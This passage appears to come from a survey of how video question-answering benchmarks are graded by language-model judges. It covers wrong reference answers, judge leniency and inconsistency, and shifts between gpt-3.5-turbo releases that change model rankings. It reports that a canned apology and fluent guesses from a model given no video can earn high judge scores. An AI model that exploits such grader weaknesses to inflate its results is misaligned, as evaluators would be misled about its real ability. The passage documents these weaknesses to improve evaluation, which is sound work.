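| Answer roughly fits but is uninformative | 16 | 32% | 21–46% |

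The 12 percent figure matters most for grading, but it is very imprecise. Wrong references would be a minor problem if they made up 6 percent of the test set, but a serious one at 24 percent. Bad grammar is often harmless, since a model can usually work out what a clumsy question means. But some questions make no sense, such as "what can singing?", which Lin and colleagues also list, with the reference answer "pain".

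They had a reason to look for faults, because their new method did no better than a simpler baseline on MSRVTT-QA and MSVD-QA, although it had done better on human-annotated datasets. They used the audit to help explain this result. They don't report whether a second person checked the labels, and judging something "uninformative" is often a matter of taste. But the examples they print are bad enough to make the general finding believable.

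### Evidence about MSVD-QA

Nobody seems to have audited the questions and answers of MSVD-QA in the same way. The closest substitute is a check of the captions. Cascianelli and colleagues asked 21 people to correct every caption in MSVD and had each correction double-checked. In the test set, 24.6 percent of the captions contained at least one error. The paper gives the types as shares of the faulty captions. As shares of all test captions, they are:

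- 12.1 percent had a grammatical error or a typo.
- 6.7 percent made no sense, were badly formed or otherwise ignored the instructions.
- 3.0 percent described a person, action or object that does not appear in the clip.
- 2.8 percent contained a name that a viewer could not infer from the clip, as in "Prabhu Deva is crying".

If a caption had several errors, the checkers recorded only the most serious one, so the real shares of typos and names are somewhat higher. MSVD-QA is older than these corrections and uses the original captions.

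These figures don't translate directly into a share of wrong reference answers, because one faulty caption can lead to several questions or to none, and a typo in the verb does no harm if the answer is the noun. The 3 percent with invented content are the most likely to produce wrong references, and some of the 6.7 percent would too. This is broadly in line with Video-QA, where Zeng and colleagues found that human checkers removed about 10 percent of the generated pairs. A reasonable guess is that between 5 and 20 percent of the references in MSVD-QA are wrong or unusable.

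The generator can also produce a bad question or answer from a correct sentence. *Just Ask* applied it to transcribed speech from instructional videos, and five people rated 100 of the results. By majority vote, 54 were badly generated and 29 more were unrelated to the video. From a sentence about a plant whose leaves grow from the center, the generator produced the question "What leaves?" and the answer "the". Spoken language is much harder to parse than captions, so the failure rate on MSVD-QA should be far lower, but questions like "what can singing?" look like the same kind of failure.

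A measure of human accuracy on MSVD-QA or MSRVTT-QA would help here, but none seems to exist. There are figures for some other datasets with automatically generated questions. In *Measuring Compositional Consistency for Video Question Answering* (2022), three annotators per question watched the clips, and the majority judged 84.4 percent of the generated answers correct. The paper quotes similar figures of 86.0 percent for AGQA, another video dataset, and 92.6 percent for CLEVR, a set of computer-rendered images. The rendering program has an exact record of each CLEVR scene, so most of the 7.4 percent disagreement is presumably human error. Disagreement between people and reference answers therefore somewhat overstates the number of bad references.

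### How a flawed reference affects the score

Suppose the clip of the crying man comes with the question "what is a man doing?" and the reference "dance". Under exact match, the correct answer "cry" scores zero. A model that answered every question correctly would score zero on every item like this, so wrong references limit its total score. A model trained on the dataset can sometimes match a wrong reference by learning which answers are common. According to *Just Ask*, the most frequent answer makes up more than 9 percent of all answers in each of MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and ActivityNet-QA.

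A judge that follows its prompt will also reject "he is crying" because it does not match "dance", which is a false rejection. If a lenient judge accepts the answer, the verdict is right, but not because of anything in the video. A text-only judge can't distinguish this case from one where the man really is dancing, because its input is the same in both, and accepting "he is crying" would then be a false acceptance. If the audit is roughly right, sound references greatly outnumber wrong ones, so this kind of leniency probably does more harm than good.

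The judge can also reward a model for repeating the caption writer's mistake. "The man is dancing" is false, but the judge would accept it as a paraphrase of the reference answer, "dance". Exact match would reject it because the strings differ.

Vague references affect exact match and language-model judging in opposite ways. Lin and colleagues give the example "who is showing something in a computer?", with the reference "someone". The answers "a boy" and "a woman" both fail exact match. A judge could reasonably accept either, although at most one of them describes the person in the clip. In the audit, 16 reference answers were uninformative, more than twice the number that were wrong or ungradable, though some may be less vague than "someone". So flawed references could well raise judged accuracy overall on MSRVTT-QA while lowering exact-match accuracy.

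A bad question can also penalize caution. If a question asks what a man is singing and nobody in the clip sings, an answer that says so will disagree with the reference, while one that names a song has some chance of a "yes" from the grader.

For comparisons between models, plainly wrong references are less damaging than they might seem. Let $w$ be the share of wrong references, and suppose that neither model gets credit on those items and that they are no harder or easier than the rest. If models $A$ and $B$ would answer shares $T_A$ and $T_B$ correctly, the measured difference is

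$$(1 - w)(T_B - T_A)$$

With $w = 0.12$, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 8.8, and the order of the models stays the same. The assumption fails if one model is better at guessing what captions tend to contain, which is likely when only one of them has trained on the dataset.

### Several references per question

Image researchers dealt with part of this problem early on. *VQA* (2015) collected ten answers to each question from ten different people, on the grounds that "white", "tan" and "off-white" may all be correct for the same object. *Just Ask* introduced a video dataset on the same principle, called iVQA. It has 10,000 clips from instructional videos, each with one question and five answers from separate workers. Yang, Miech and colleagues, who made it, checked the annotations by hand and removed questions that a person could answer without the video. If $c(a)$ is the number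 of workers who gave answer $a$, then a model that gives this answer scores

$$\text{acc}(a) = \min\left(\frac{c(a)}{2},\, 1\right)$$

For the question "What is in the man's hand?", three workers wrote "shovel" and two wrote "spade", so both answers earn full credit. For another question, four wrote "teapot" and one wrote "pot", so "pot" earns half credit. The rule still compares strings, so it needs no judge.

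The agreement figures for iVQA show how much a single reference would miss. All five workers gave the same answer to 27.0 percent of the questions, exactly four agreed on 21.4 percent, exactly three on 28.9 percent, and at most two on nearly all the rest. In 27.5 percent of cases, two different answers each had the support of at least two workers. From these shares one can work out how often two workers, picked at random for the same question, wrote the same string. There are ten possible pairs among five workers. If four agree, six of the pairs match. If three agree, three pairs match, and if only two agree, one does. A second answer with two supporters adds one more matching pair:

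$$0.270 \cdot 1 + 0.214 \cdot 0.6 + 0.289 \cdot 0.3 + 0.226 \cdot 0.1 + 0.275 \cdot 0.1 \approx 0.535$$

So a person who had watched the clip would score only about 54 percent by exact match if the dataset stored one other person's answer. With the other four workers' answers as references and iVQA's scoring rule, the same calculation gives about 71 percent. The questions were carefully checked and are about visible objects and places, and workers were told to give the answer that most people would give. MSVD-QA's questions differ, so these numbers don't transfer directly, but there is little reason to expect much better agreement on a single word there.

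Several references don't help if all the annotators misread the question, and a correct answer that none of them thought of still scores zero. Collecting them is also expensive. iVQA's 50,000 human-written answers cover a fifth as many questions as a program generated for MSVD-QA. Having several references seems to explain at least part of ProViQ's larger gain over FrozenBiLM on iVQA, where it scored 50.7 percent against 26.8, a gain of 24 points, compared with less than four on MSVD-QA. Choudhury and colleagues say the multiple correct answers make matching to a fixed vocabulary "much more forgiving", though ProViQ's image tools may also be better suited to iVQA's questions about objects.

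## Which wrong answers does the judge accept?

Even when a reference answer is sound, it is often unclear whether a model's answer matches it. The Video-ChatGPT prompt gives a rule only for synonyms and paraphrases. The table sorts the unclear cases into seven kinds, with invented examples.

| Kind of answer | Question and reference | Model's answer | Does it deserve credit? | Where people could disagree |
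|---|---|---|---|---|
| True synonym | what is a man sitting on? "sofa" | "a couch" | Yes | Words that few people use, such as "feline" for "cat" |
| Broader term | what is a woman playing? "guitar" | "an instrument" | Partial credit at most | How specific the answer needs to be |
| Narrower term | what is running? "dog" | "a poodle" | Yes, if the dog is a poodle | Whether to trust a detail that the reference can't confirm |
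| Related but different thing | what is a woman playing? "guitar" | "a violin" | No | Things with a blurred border, such as a truck and a van |
| Reference word inside a long answer | what is a man cutting? "onion" | "A man cuts a carrot next to an onion." | Only if the word has the right role | Answers that are partly right or contradict themselves |
| No answer to the question | what is a man cutting? "onion" | "The video shows a man in a kitchen." | No | Answers that imply the right word without stating it |
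| Refusal | what is a man cutting? "onion" | "Sorry, I can't identify what is in the video." | No | Questions with a false premise, where declining is right |

Synonyms of the expected answer are the easiest to accept, but *From Image to Language* (2023), a survey of question answering about images, calls even "feline" an undesirable answer where people would say "cat". The word choice might matter in a test of natural conversation, but it hardly matters when testing whether a model recognized the animal.

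Broader and narrower terms cause different problems for a judge that can't see the clip. If the reference "dog" is right, "an animal" must also be right, though it may be too vague. "A poodle" is specific enough but may be false. *Weakly-Supervised Visual-Retriever-Reader for Knowledge-based Question Answering* (2021) describes a scoring method for image questions that puts the reference answer and the model's answer into the same sentence and measures how strongly the reference version implies the other. The method treats broader and narrower answers differently because "a dog is running" implies "an animal is running" but not "a poodle is running".

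A text-only judge can use the reference to confirm a broader answer, but never a narrower one. This is a problem because a good video model will often be more specific than a one-word reference, for example by naming the breed when the reference is "dog". A strict judge would penalize the model for that, while a lenient judge would accept the answer but would also give credit to a model that made the breed up.

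### Answers from a model that saw no video

In *Lost in Time*, Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024) gave language models the questions from three of the short-answer datasets without the videos. GPT-3.5 then graded the answers in the usual way. Any answer the judge accepts in this setting is either a lucky guess or a wrong answer.

In one case, the text-only model Llama 3 answered with a general list of desert plants ("Cacti, succulents, ocotillo, mesquite", and so on). GPT-3.5 marked the list as correct and gave it the highest score, although it had nothing to do with the video. Cores and colleagues suspect that the judge ignored the reference answer and assessed only how well the response fitted the question. If so, a fluent and plausible wrong answer could be more likely to pass than a clumsy one.

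In two other cases the reference was "man", and Llama 3 named a particular person. A name is more specific than "man" and is wrong unless that person is in the clip. GPT-3.5 graded the two answers completely differently. Cores and colleagues suggest that this is because both models associate "keyboard" with "Elton", presumably the musician Elton John. A judge that shares the associations of the model it grades may be more likely to accept that model's guesses.

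GPT-3.5 accepted 29.1 percent of Llama 3's answers across all of MSVD-QA. Many of these must have been correct guesses, since "man" is likely to be right for any "who" question. The share of Llama 3's answers that the judge wrongly accepted is therefore at most 29.1 percent, and probably well below that.

The mean judge score for the same answers was 2.6 out of 5, which is high for a model that had only the questions. Even if every accepted answer received a 5, the rejected ones must have averaged at least 1.5. Tarsier-34B, a strong video model, scored 4.2 with the videos, so the model without them reached more than half of Tarsier-34B's score.

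### The apology

In *Beyond Raw Videos*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested refusals directly. They built a benchmark of edited videos, mostly from TikTok, with 439 test questions about visual effects, funny clips, memes and games. They answered every question with "Sorry, I can't help with identifying or making assumptions about content in videos". With GPT-3.5 as judge, this refusal and two real models had the following accuracy.

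| Type of video | Apology | LLaMA-VID | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | 38.1% | 15.9% | 55.4% |
| Funny clips | 56.6% | 31.9% | 66.9% |
| Memes | 57.3% | 21.6% | 89.1% |
| Games | 64.0% | 36.0% | 82.9% |

The apology beat LLaMA-VID, an open video model, by a wide margin in every category, but didn't beat GPT-4V, OpenAI's model for images, in any. It did outscore GPT-4V on parts of the Video-ChatGPT benchmark, which tests longer descriptions, by 4.4 to 3.6 out of 5 for correctness and 4.7 to 3.4 for understanding of time. When Xu, Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 as judge, the apology's accuracy on the edited videos fell to zero in all four categories.

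The apology's mean scores were 1.6, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by the corresponding accuracy gives about 4.2. This is consistent with GPT-3.5 giving the apology a 4 or 5 when it accepted the answer and a 0 when it rejected it. Perhaps the grades were so far apart because GPT-3.5 sometimes treated the apology as a responsible reply to a question about people in a video, and so rated its politeness instead of its content. This explanation is a guess.

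Both tests in which the apology scored well use long reference answers, usually a full sentence or more, so the result doesn't transfer directly to MSVD-QA. GPT-3.5 may reject an apology far more often there, because it has nothing in common with a reference such as "ball". For ActivityNet-QA, whose references are also short, Xu, Zhu and colleagues filtered out answers that contained "sorry" or "apologize" and reported results only for real models. The bias can still affect a comparison between real models, because GPT-4V often apologizes without being prompted to.

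### Fifty gradings of the same answer

In the cases so far, the judge graded each answer only once. *TS-LLaVA* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the judge would repeat its verdict. The paper's system answers questions about video using an image model with no video training. Two of its graded answers, one from TGIF-QA and one from MSVD-QA, were each graded 50 more times with the standard prompt and GPT-3.5-turbo-0125 as judge.

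The TGIF-QA question was "what is the very fit male?", and the reference answer was "underwear". The question is apparently missing a verb, such as "wearing". The model replied with several sentences about a muscular man in various poses and mentioned that he was "wearing boxer shorts", which are a kind of underwear. It's hard to say what grade would be fair, since nobody could tell from the question that it was about clothes.

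The MSVD-QA question was "what is getting kicked into the goal?", with the reference "ball". The model again wrote a whole paragraph. Its most direct answer was the garbled sentence "The goal is being kicked into it by a player", which literally means that the player kicks the goal. The model then wrote that the ball moves closer to the goal and ended with the player "kicking the ball towards the goal", but it never stated that the ball went in.

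| | "Underwear" item | "Ball" item |
|---|---|---|
| Result on record | yes, 5 | yes, 3 |
| Runs with "yes" | 38 | 8 |
| Runs with "no" | 12 | 42 |
| Runs with score 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Runs with score 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Runs with score 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Runs with score 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Runs with score 5 | 24 | 0 |
| Mean score | 4.02 | 2.18 |

For the first item, the judge returned the recorded "yes, 5" in only 24 of the 50 runs and "no" in 12. For the second item, it reversed the recorded "yes" in 42 of the 50 runs, so the verdict counted towards the model's accuracy was an unusual one.

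A patient reader would probably accept the second answer, because it names the ball as the thing the player kicks, though a stricter reader would object to the garbled sentence. If the patient reader is right, the 42 "no" verdicts are false rejections. The repeats therefore don't show that the judge was too lenient with this answer.

Two items show that verdicts can be unstable, but they can't show how often. Qu and colleagues describe the items as randomly selected. If only one item in ten were this unstable, there would be a 1% chance that two randomly selected items would both be unstable, which suggests that the problem isn't rare. But both answers are long and rambling, and a model that answers "ball" would presumably get the same verdict nearly every time.

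Random changes of verdict also matter less for a whole dataset than for a single answer, because they mostly cancel out. Suppose that every verdict on the 13,157 test questions of MSVD-QA were as uncertain as the one on the "underwear" item, with a 76 percent chance of "yes". The standard deviation of judged accuracy from one grading to the next would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{13{,}157}} \approx 0.0037$$

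or less than 0.4 percentage points. A steady tendency to accept a certain kind of wrong answer does not cancel out in this way, however many questions there are.

### When the verdict and the score disagree

The judge's verdict and score sometimes contradict each other. When Song and colleagues evaluated MovieChat, the predecessor of MovieChat+, their judge, GPT-3.5, sometimes returned "yes" with a score of 0 or "no" with a score of 5. Changing the prompt didn't help, so they went through the replies by hand and kept only those in which the verdict and score were consistent. They applied the same filter to a second judge, Anthropic's Claude.

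These contradictions appeared on MovieChat-1K, a benchmark of film and television clips averaging more than nine minutes. The videos are far longer than those in MSVD-QA, but the reference answers are similar, averaging 2.3 words, and the prompt is the same. Since the judge never sees the video, there is little reason to think the contradictions depend on its length. Cores and colleagues also found contradictory scores on simple yes-or-no questions for which GPT-3.5 had given the right verdict.

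The filter removes replies that are certainly faulty, but it can't catch a consistent mistake, such as the top score for the list of desert plants. It may also change which questions count. If contradictions occur mostly on doubtful answers, removing those replies leaves the easier cases, and two models may be scored on different sets of questions. Song and colleagues don't report how many replies they discarded, so it is hard to know how much this matters.

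Researchers can also avoid the conflict by using only one of the two outputs. *Towards Video Thinking Test* (2025) uses nearly the same prompt for another video benchmark but counts an answer as correct if its score is 3 or higher, regardless of the yes/no verdict. This rule would have changed some of the results for the "underwear" item. Of its 12 "no" verdicts, 10 came with a score of 2, so the other two must have come with a 3 or a 4.

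### Comparisons with human ratings

Individual mistakes show what can go wrong, but only a comparison with people on a sample of answers can show how large the overall error is. Fang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *MMBench-Video*, made such a comparison for their own benchmark of YouTube videos. They drew 100 questions at random, and two of them rated the answers of Video-LLaVA and GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 3. For each judge they then calculated the mean absolute error,

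$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \left|s_i - h_i\right|$$

where $s_i$ is the judge's score for answer $i$ and $h_i$ is the average of the two human ratings.

| Judge | Error on Video-LLaVA's answers | Error on GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | 0.98 | 0.815 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 | 0.89 | 0.685 |
| GPT-4-turbo-1106 | 0.36 | 0.295 |
| GPT-4-turbo-0125 | 0.36 | 0.255 |
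| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 0.41 | 0.320 |

An error of 0.98 is large on a scale from 0 to 3, and it is nearly three times the error of either GPT-4 release. The two GPT-3.5 releases also differ from each other.

The mean scores on the full benchmark indicate that GPT-3.5 scores too high, a direction that the absolute error can't show. GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 gave Video-LLaVA an average of 2.09, while the GPT-4 release of the same date gave it 1.05. Fang and colleagues observe that GPT-3.5 mostly gives scores of 2 and 3. This inflates Video-LLaVA's score more than GPT-4o's, because the weaker model gives more wrong answers that a lenient judge can accept. GPT-4o's lead over Video-LLaVA was 0.57 points with the GPT-4 judge and 0.36 with GPT-3.5.

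Some other judges besides GPT-3.5 also err towards acceptance. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges of text-only tasks such as mathematics, found that 60 to 65 percent of the three best judges' errors came from accepting a wrong answer.

The MMBench-Video result is still indirect evidence about MSVD-QA. Reference answers average 8.4 words in MMBench-Video and are always one word in MSVD-QA. The MMBench-Video judge also has to give each answer one of four grades, and deciding how much of a long reference an answer covers is probably harder than deciding whether "soccer ball" matches "ball". The human raters were also researchers proposing GPT-4 as a better judge, though their expectations alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

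The human ratings for MovieChat-1K are closer to the short-answer datasets and give a less one-sided picture. Song and colleagues had people rate the answers blind. These are the accuracies for questions about a whole video, with three questions for each of the 100 test videos.

| Model | GPT-3.5 | Human raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieChat | 67.8% | 63.7% | +4.1 |
| Video Chat | 61.0% | 60.2% | +0.8 |
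| Video-LLaMA | 51.4% | 56.3% | −4.9 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 44.2% | 58.7% | −14.5 |

GPT-3.5 was more lenient than people towards two of the models and stricter towards the other two. It was much stricter towards Video-ChatGPT, so MovieChat's lead over that model was 23.6 points in GPT-3.5's grading but only 5.0 points in the human grading. GPT-3.5 ranked Video-ChatGPT last, while the human raters ranked it ahead of Video-LLaMA.

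These are net differences. False acceptances and false rejections partly cancel out, so the 0.8 points for Video Chat could hide many mistakes of both kinds. If the human raters watched the videos, they may also have accepted true answers that differ from the reference. That would explain some of the judge's apparent strictness, but it doesn't obviously explain why Video-ChatGPT lost so many more points than the other models.

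One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 sometimes penalizes extra detail. Xu, Zhu and colleagues show examples, from the benchmark for longer descriptions, in which it marked an answer down for giving more detail than the reference, although they considered the detail correct to some extent. They found that GPT-4 tends to score such answers highly because of its background knowledge. That is better if the detail is true, but background knowledge can only make a detail plausible, and a judge that rewards plausible details will also reward some that the model being graded invented. GPT-3.5 was also too lenient in one of the examples, where it favored an answer that said there was no object in the video.

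Nobody seems to have published a false-acceptance rate for MSVD-QA. To measure it, people would have to watch the clips, decide which of a model's answers are wrong, and count how many of those the judge accepts. Choudhury and colleagues reported frequent mistakes without counting them, and the 50-run test covers a single MSVD-QA answer. Researchers have measured the rate for newer judges on other video datasets, and *S-EMBER* (2026) reports 1.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash. That figure is weak evidence for GPT-3.5's rate on MSVD-QA, because both the judge and the reference answers are different.

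## How much does accuracy change when the judge changes?

The evaluation code for Video-ChatGPT, which most later papers reuse, uses "gpt-3.5-turbo" as its judge. Between March 2023 and October 2026, that name referred to three different models in turn. A researcher who ran the same code on the same answers in early June 2023 and again in July would have got different accuracies, and nothing in the code's output would have shown that the model had changed.

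OpenAI labels each release with a month and day, so gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 dates from March 1, 2023. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) announced that the bare name gpt-3.5-turbo would move from 0301 to 0613 on June 27. *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced the next move, from 0613 to 0125, which took place in February 2024. The bare name never pointed to 1106, the November 2023 release, so only people who requested that release by its full name used it as a judge.

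In a note added to the 2023 announcement, OpenAI warned developers that a new release may do worse on some tasks even if most measures improve. Developers could avoid such changes by requesting a dated release, which OpenAI promised not to alter. But many video researchers neither requested a dated release nor stated in their papers which release they had used.

### One video model under four judge versions

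Wu measured the effect with LLaVA-1.5 13B, an image chat model that received a few frames from each clip.

| Judge version | When "gpt-3.5-turbo" meant this version | MSVD-QA accuracy | MSVD-QA mean score | ActivityNet-QA accuracy | ActivityNet-QA mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0301 | March to June 2023 | 82.4% | 4.0 | 59.1% | 3.6 |
| 0613 | June 2023 to February 2024 | 71.8% | 3.80 | 54.5% | 3.46 |
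| 1106 | never | 74.4% | 3.95 | 54.4% | 3.52 |
| 0125 | February 2024 to October 2026 | 74.4% | 4.06 | 51.6% | 3.54 |

Changing the judge from version 0301 to version 0613 lowered the model's accuracy by 10.6 points on MSVD-QA and 14.4 points on MSRVTT-QA. By comparison, replacing the model's 7-billion-parameter language model with the 13-billion one raised accuracy on MSVD-QA by 0.6 to 0.9 points, depending on the judge version.

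Adding or subtracting a constant cannot correct old scores for a change of judge version, because the difference in leniency between versions depends on the dataset. The last release, 0125, gives accuracy 2.6 points higher than 0613 on MSVD-QA but 2.9 points lower on ActivityNet-QA. The smaller LLaVA-1.5 shows the same pattern (up 2.6 on MSVD-QA, down 2.5 on ActivityNet-QA), and both differences are too large to come from randomness between runs.

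ActivityNet-QA has many yes-or-no questions, which leave little room for leniency. That could explain why the first change of judge lowered accuracy there by only 4.6 points. It doesn't explain why 0125 became stricter on this dataset but more generous on the other, and Wu doesn't explain it either.

Changing the judge can affect accuracy and the mean judge score differently. Switching from the 0613 release to 0125 lowered accuracy on ActivityNet-QA by 2.9 points but raised the mean score slightly, from 3.46 to 3.54. On MSVD-QA, the 0301 and 0125 releases gave nearly the same mean score, but their accuracies differed by eight points. Which release appears more lenient can therefore depend on whether a paper reports accuracy or the mean score.

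These differences also understate how many verdicts changed. If two judges grade the same set of answers, then

$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} = f_{\text{no}\to\text{yes}} - f_{\text{yes}\to\text{no}}$$

where each $f$ is the share of answers whose verdict changed in that direction. The 10.6-point drop means that at least 10.6 percent of the verdicts changed. On ActivityNet-QA, 0613 and 1106 differ by only 0.1 points, but they could still disagree about many individual answers. Wu doesn't report how many verdicts changed in each direction.

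The totals also don't show which release came closest to the true accuracy. The fall from 82.4 to 71.8 percent could mean that 0301 accepted many wrong answers, that 0613 rejected many right ones, or both. Wu did not compare the releases' grades with human ratings, which could have answered the question.

Results from a different task weakly suggest that 0613 answers "yes" unusually rarely. *On Sarcasm Detection with OpenAI GPT-based Models* (2023) tested three releases on a balanced set of sarcastic and sincere texts. The 0301 and 1106 releases detected a fair amount of the sarcasm, although their accuracy was below 60 percent. The 0613 release detected almost none, so it scored exactly 50 percent. The low MSVD-QA accuracies under 0613 fit this pattern, but detecting sarcasm is very different from comparing two short answers.

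The choice of judge release hardly affected scores on the Video-ChatGPT benchmark for longer descriptions, where the judge rates five qualities. LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 2.88, 2.90 and 2.88 for correctness under 0301, 0613 and 0125, and its scores for the other four qualities changed just as little. The instability seems specific to grading short answers. Perhaps one-word reference answers produce more borderline cases, but nobody seems to have tested this.

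### Seven models and three releases

Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, ran a broader version of the same test. They used 0301, 0613 and 1106 to grade five older models and two versions of LLaVA-Hound, their own video model based on Video-LLaVA. One version had only supervised training, and the other had preference training as well.

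Their results agree well with Wu's where the two overlap. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the range over the seven models and their average in brackets.

| Dataset | 0301 to 0613, Zhang and colleagues | 0301 to 0613, Wu (13B) | 0613 to 1106, Zhang and colleagues | 0613 to 1106, Wu (13B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | −7.8 to −10.5 (−9.6) | −10.6 | +2.2 to +5.4 (+3.7) | +2.6 |
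| MSRVTT-QA | −12.0 to −15.1 (−13.6) | −14.4 | +1.9 to +6.6 (+3.9) | – |
| TGIF-QA | −8.5 to −14.1 (−10.6) | – | −0.1 to +8.6 (+3.2) | – |
| ActivityNet-QA | – | −4.6 | – | −0.1 |

The ranges are another reason not to use a fixed correction. On TGIF-QA, the 1106 judge gave Video-ChatGPT almost the same accuracy as the 0613 judge, but it gave the preference-trained LLaVA-Hound 8.6 points more. The judge version therefore also affects the measured gain from preference training. In general, a judge's leniency depends on both the dataset and how a model words its answers, so a new judge can change how the models rank.

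Zhang and colleagues conclude that the order of the models by average accuracy over the three datasets is relatively stable. All seven models keep the same rank by this average under all three releases. The order is less stable within individual datasets, for example on MSRVTT-QA.

| Model | 0301 | 0613 | 1106 | Place on the three-dataset average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Hound, preference-trained | 82.10 (1st) | 70.15 (1st) | 76.75 (1st) | 1st |
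| LLaVA-Hound, supervised | 73.85 (2nd) | 58.73 (joint 5th) | 64.13 (2nd) | 2nd |
| LLaMA-VID 13B | 73.63 (3rd) | 59.82 (2nd) | 63.16 (3rd) | 3rd |
| Video-LLaVA | 73.29 (4th) | 58.97 (3rd) | 62.70 (4th) | 5th |
| LLaMA-VID 7B | 71.94 (5th) | 58.73 (joint 5th) | 62.09 (joint 5th) | 4th |
| Video-ChatGPT | 71.67 (6th) | 58.90 (4th) | 62.09 (joint 5th) | 6th |
| Chat-UniVi | 66.92 (7th) | 53.08 (7th) | 55.02 (7th) | 7th |

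The supervised LLaVA-Hound ranks second under 0301, joint fifth under 0613 and second again under 1106. Between 0301 and 0613, four of the 21 pairs of models change order and one becomes tied. On MSVD-QA and TGIF-QA, only the bottom two models, Video-ChatGPT and Chat-UniVi, swap places.

These changes are among models with similar scores. Under 0613, the models from second to joint fifth place lie within 1.1 points of each other, and the best model is easy to tell from the worst under every judge version. But small differences are often exactly what a paper is meant to measure. For example, LLaVA-Hound is based on Video-LLaVA, so readers may want to know whether its supervised training improved on the original. With that training, its accuracy on MSRVTT-QA was 0.6 points higher than Video-LLaVA's under 0301, 0.2 points lower under 0613 and 1.4 points higher under 1106, so a reader's conclusion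 could depend on which judge version was used.

When the judge changed from 0301 to 0613, the supervised LLaVA-Hound went from 2.2 percentage points ahead of Video-ChatGPT to 0.2 points behind it. Random changes in verdicts are unlikely to explain all of this. If Zhang and colleagues graded all of the roughly 73,000 test questions in MSRVTT-QA, the standard deviation of accuracy between runs would be below 0.2 points even if every verdict were a coin toss.

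### The published score of Video-ChatGPT

Zhang and colleagues also got accuracies for Video-ChatGPT that differ widely from the ones Maaz and colleagues published. The mean judge scores, shown here in brackets, differ widely too. The judge version may not explain these differences.

| Dataset | Published | Re-graded, 0301 | Re-graded, 0613 | Re-graded, 1106 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSVD-QA | 64.9 (3.3) | 78.6 (4.00) | 68.6 (3.80) | 73.0 (4.01) |
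| MSRVTT-QA | 49.3 (2.8) | 71.7 (3.63) | 58.9 (3.36) | 62.1 (3.61) |
| TGIF-QA | 51.4 (3.0) | 56.3 (3.45) | 47.8 (3.21) | 47.8 (3.36) |

The Video-ChatGPT paper first appeared in June 2023, before the bare name moved to 0613, so Wu marks its judge as probably 0301. If so, the published accuracy on MSVD-QA should be close to 78.6, but it is nearly 14 points lower. On MSRVTT-QA it is more than 22 points lower. Perhaps Maaz and colleagues did some of the grading after the switch, for a later version of the paper. But the 0613 results don't match the published ones either, as accuracy is higher on MSVD-QA and MSRVTT-QA and lower on TGIF-QA. The published mean scores are lower than all the re-graded ones.

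Something besides the judge version probably changed. Zhang and colleagues ran the public model themselves, so they graded new answers, which could differ from the originals because of the model files, the number of frames or the wording of the video model's prompt. The two groups may also have used different sets of questions or treated unreadable judge replies differently. There is no direct evidence for any of these explanations.

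Wu also re-ran Video-ChatGPT with 0613 as the judge and found that the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained weights it started from. With 100 frames per clip, the untrained weights scored 68.1 percent on MSVD-QA, above the published 64.9 percent for the trained model. Wu's mean judge score for the trained model was 3.68, while Zhang and colleagues got 3.80 with the same judge version. Naming the judge version narrows the differences between laboratories but evidently doesn't remove them.

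Video-LLaVA's reported accuracy on TGIF-QA also differs between papers. It is 70.0 percent in some tables and 47.1 percent in the 2026 paper by Shin and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues obtained 58.3, 48.4 and 51.2 percent under the three judge releases. The 47.1 figure is close to the lowest of these results, but 70.0 is more than 11 points above the highest, so the judge version can't account for most of the gap. A different selection of questions seems more likely, especially since Xu and colleagues list several other systems between 73 and 79 percent on TGIF-QA.

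### New results next to old ones

Suppose that a paper compares a new model $B$, graded by a new judge version, with a copied score for an older model $A$. The difference that readers see is

$$J_{\text{new}}(B) - J_{\text{old}}(A) = \left[J_{\text{new}}(B) - J_{\text{new}}(A)\right] + \left[J_{\text{new}}(A) - J_{\text{old}}(A)\right]$$

The first bracket compares the two models under one judge. The second is the effect of changing the judge, which does not depend on $B$. Changing from 0301 to 0613 lowers accuracy on MSVD-QA by around 10 points, so a model that was really eight points better would have looked about two points worse. Changing from 0613 to 0125 raises accuracy by around 2.6 points, enough to make a model of equal quality look like a modest advance.

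At least one model's published lead probably comes from its judge version. VaQuitA, a video model from December 2023, has a published accuracy of 74.6 percent on MSVD-QA and 68.6 percent on MSRVTT-QA. These scores are nearly 4 and more than 9 points above those of Video-LLaVA, which came out a month earlier and has 70.7 and 59.2 percent. VaQuitA's developers used 0301, as Wu notes, while Video-LLaVA's scores almost certainly come from 0613, since re-grading with that version gives very similar values on both datasets. When Zhang and colleagues graded Video-LLaVA with 0301, it scored 81.4 and 73.3 percent, about 7 and 5 points above VaQuitA.

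Video-ChatGPT's low published scores affect comparisons in other papers, because many papers copy them. Chat-UniVi's published accuracy on MSRVTT-QA is 54.6 percent, more than five points above Video-ChatGPT's 49.3. But when Zhang and colleagues graded both models, Video-ChatGPT led by 4.8 to 7.1 points under every judge release they tried.

Song and colleagues compare MovieChat+'s 76.5 percent on MSVD-QA with Video-ChatGPT's published 64.9, a lead of 11.6 points. Against Video-ChatGPT's re-graded scores, the result ranges from a lead of 8 points to a deficit of 2. The paper appeared in April 2024, when the judge's unversioned name pointed to version 0125. Wu's model scored the same under 0125 and 1106 on this dataset, so Video-ChatGPT would perhaps have scored about 73 percent under 0125. That would reduce MovieChat+'s lead to three or four points.

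Some researchers have since become more careful about judge versions. Xu and colleagues cite Wu's finding and state that they graded SlowFast-LLaVA with 0125, but they put the results in the same table as published scores from older or unknown judge versions. *SlowFast-LLaVA-1.5* (2025), which covers a later version of the system, warns that its 0125 results "cannot be directly compared" with work that used 0613 or an unknown version.

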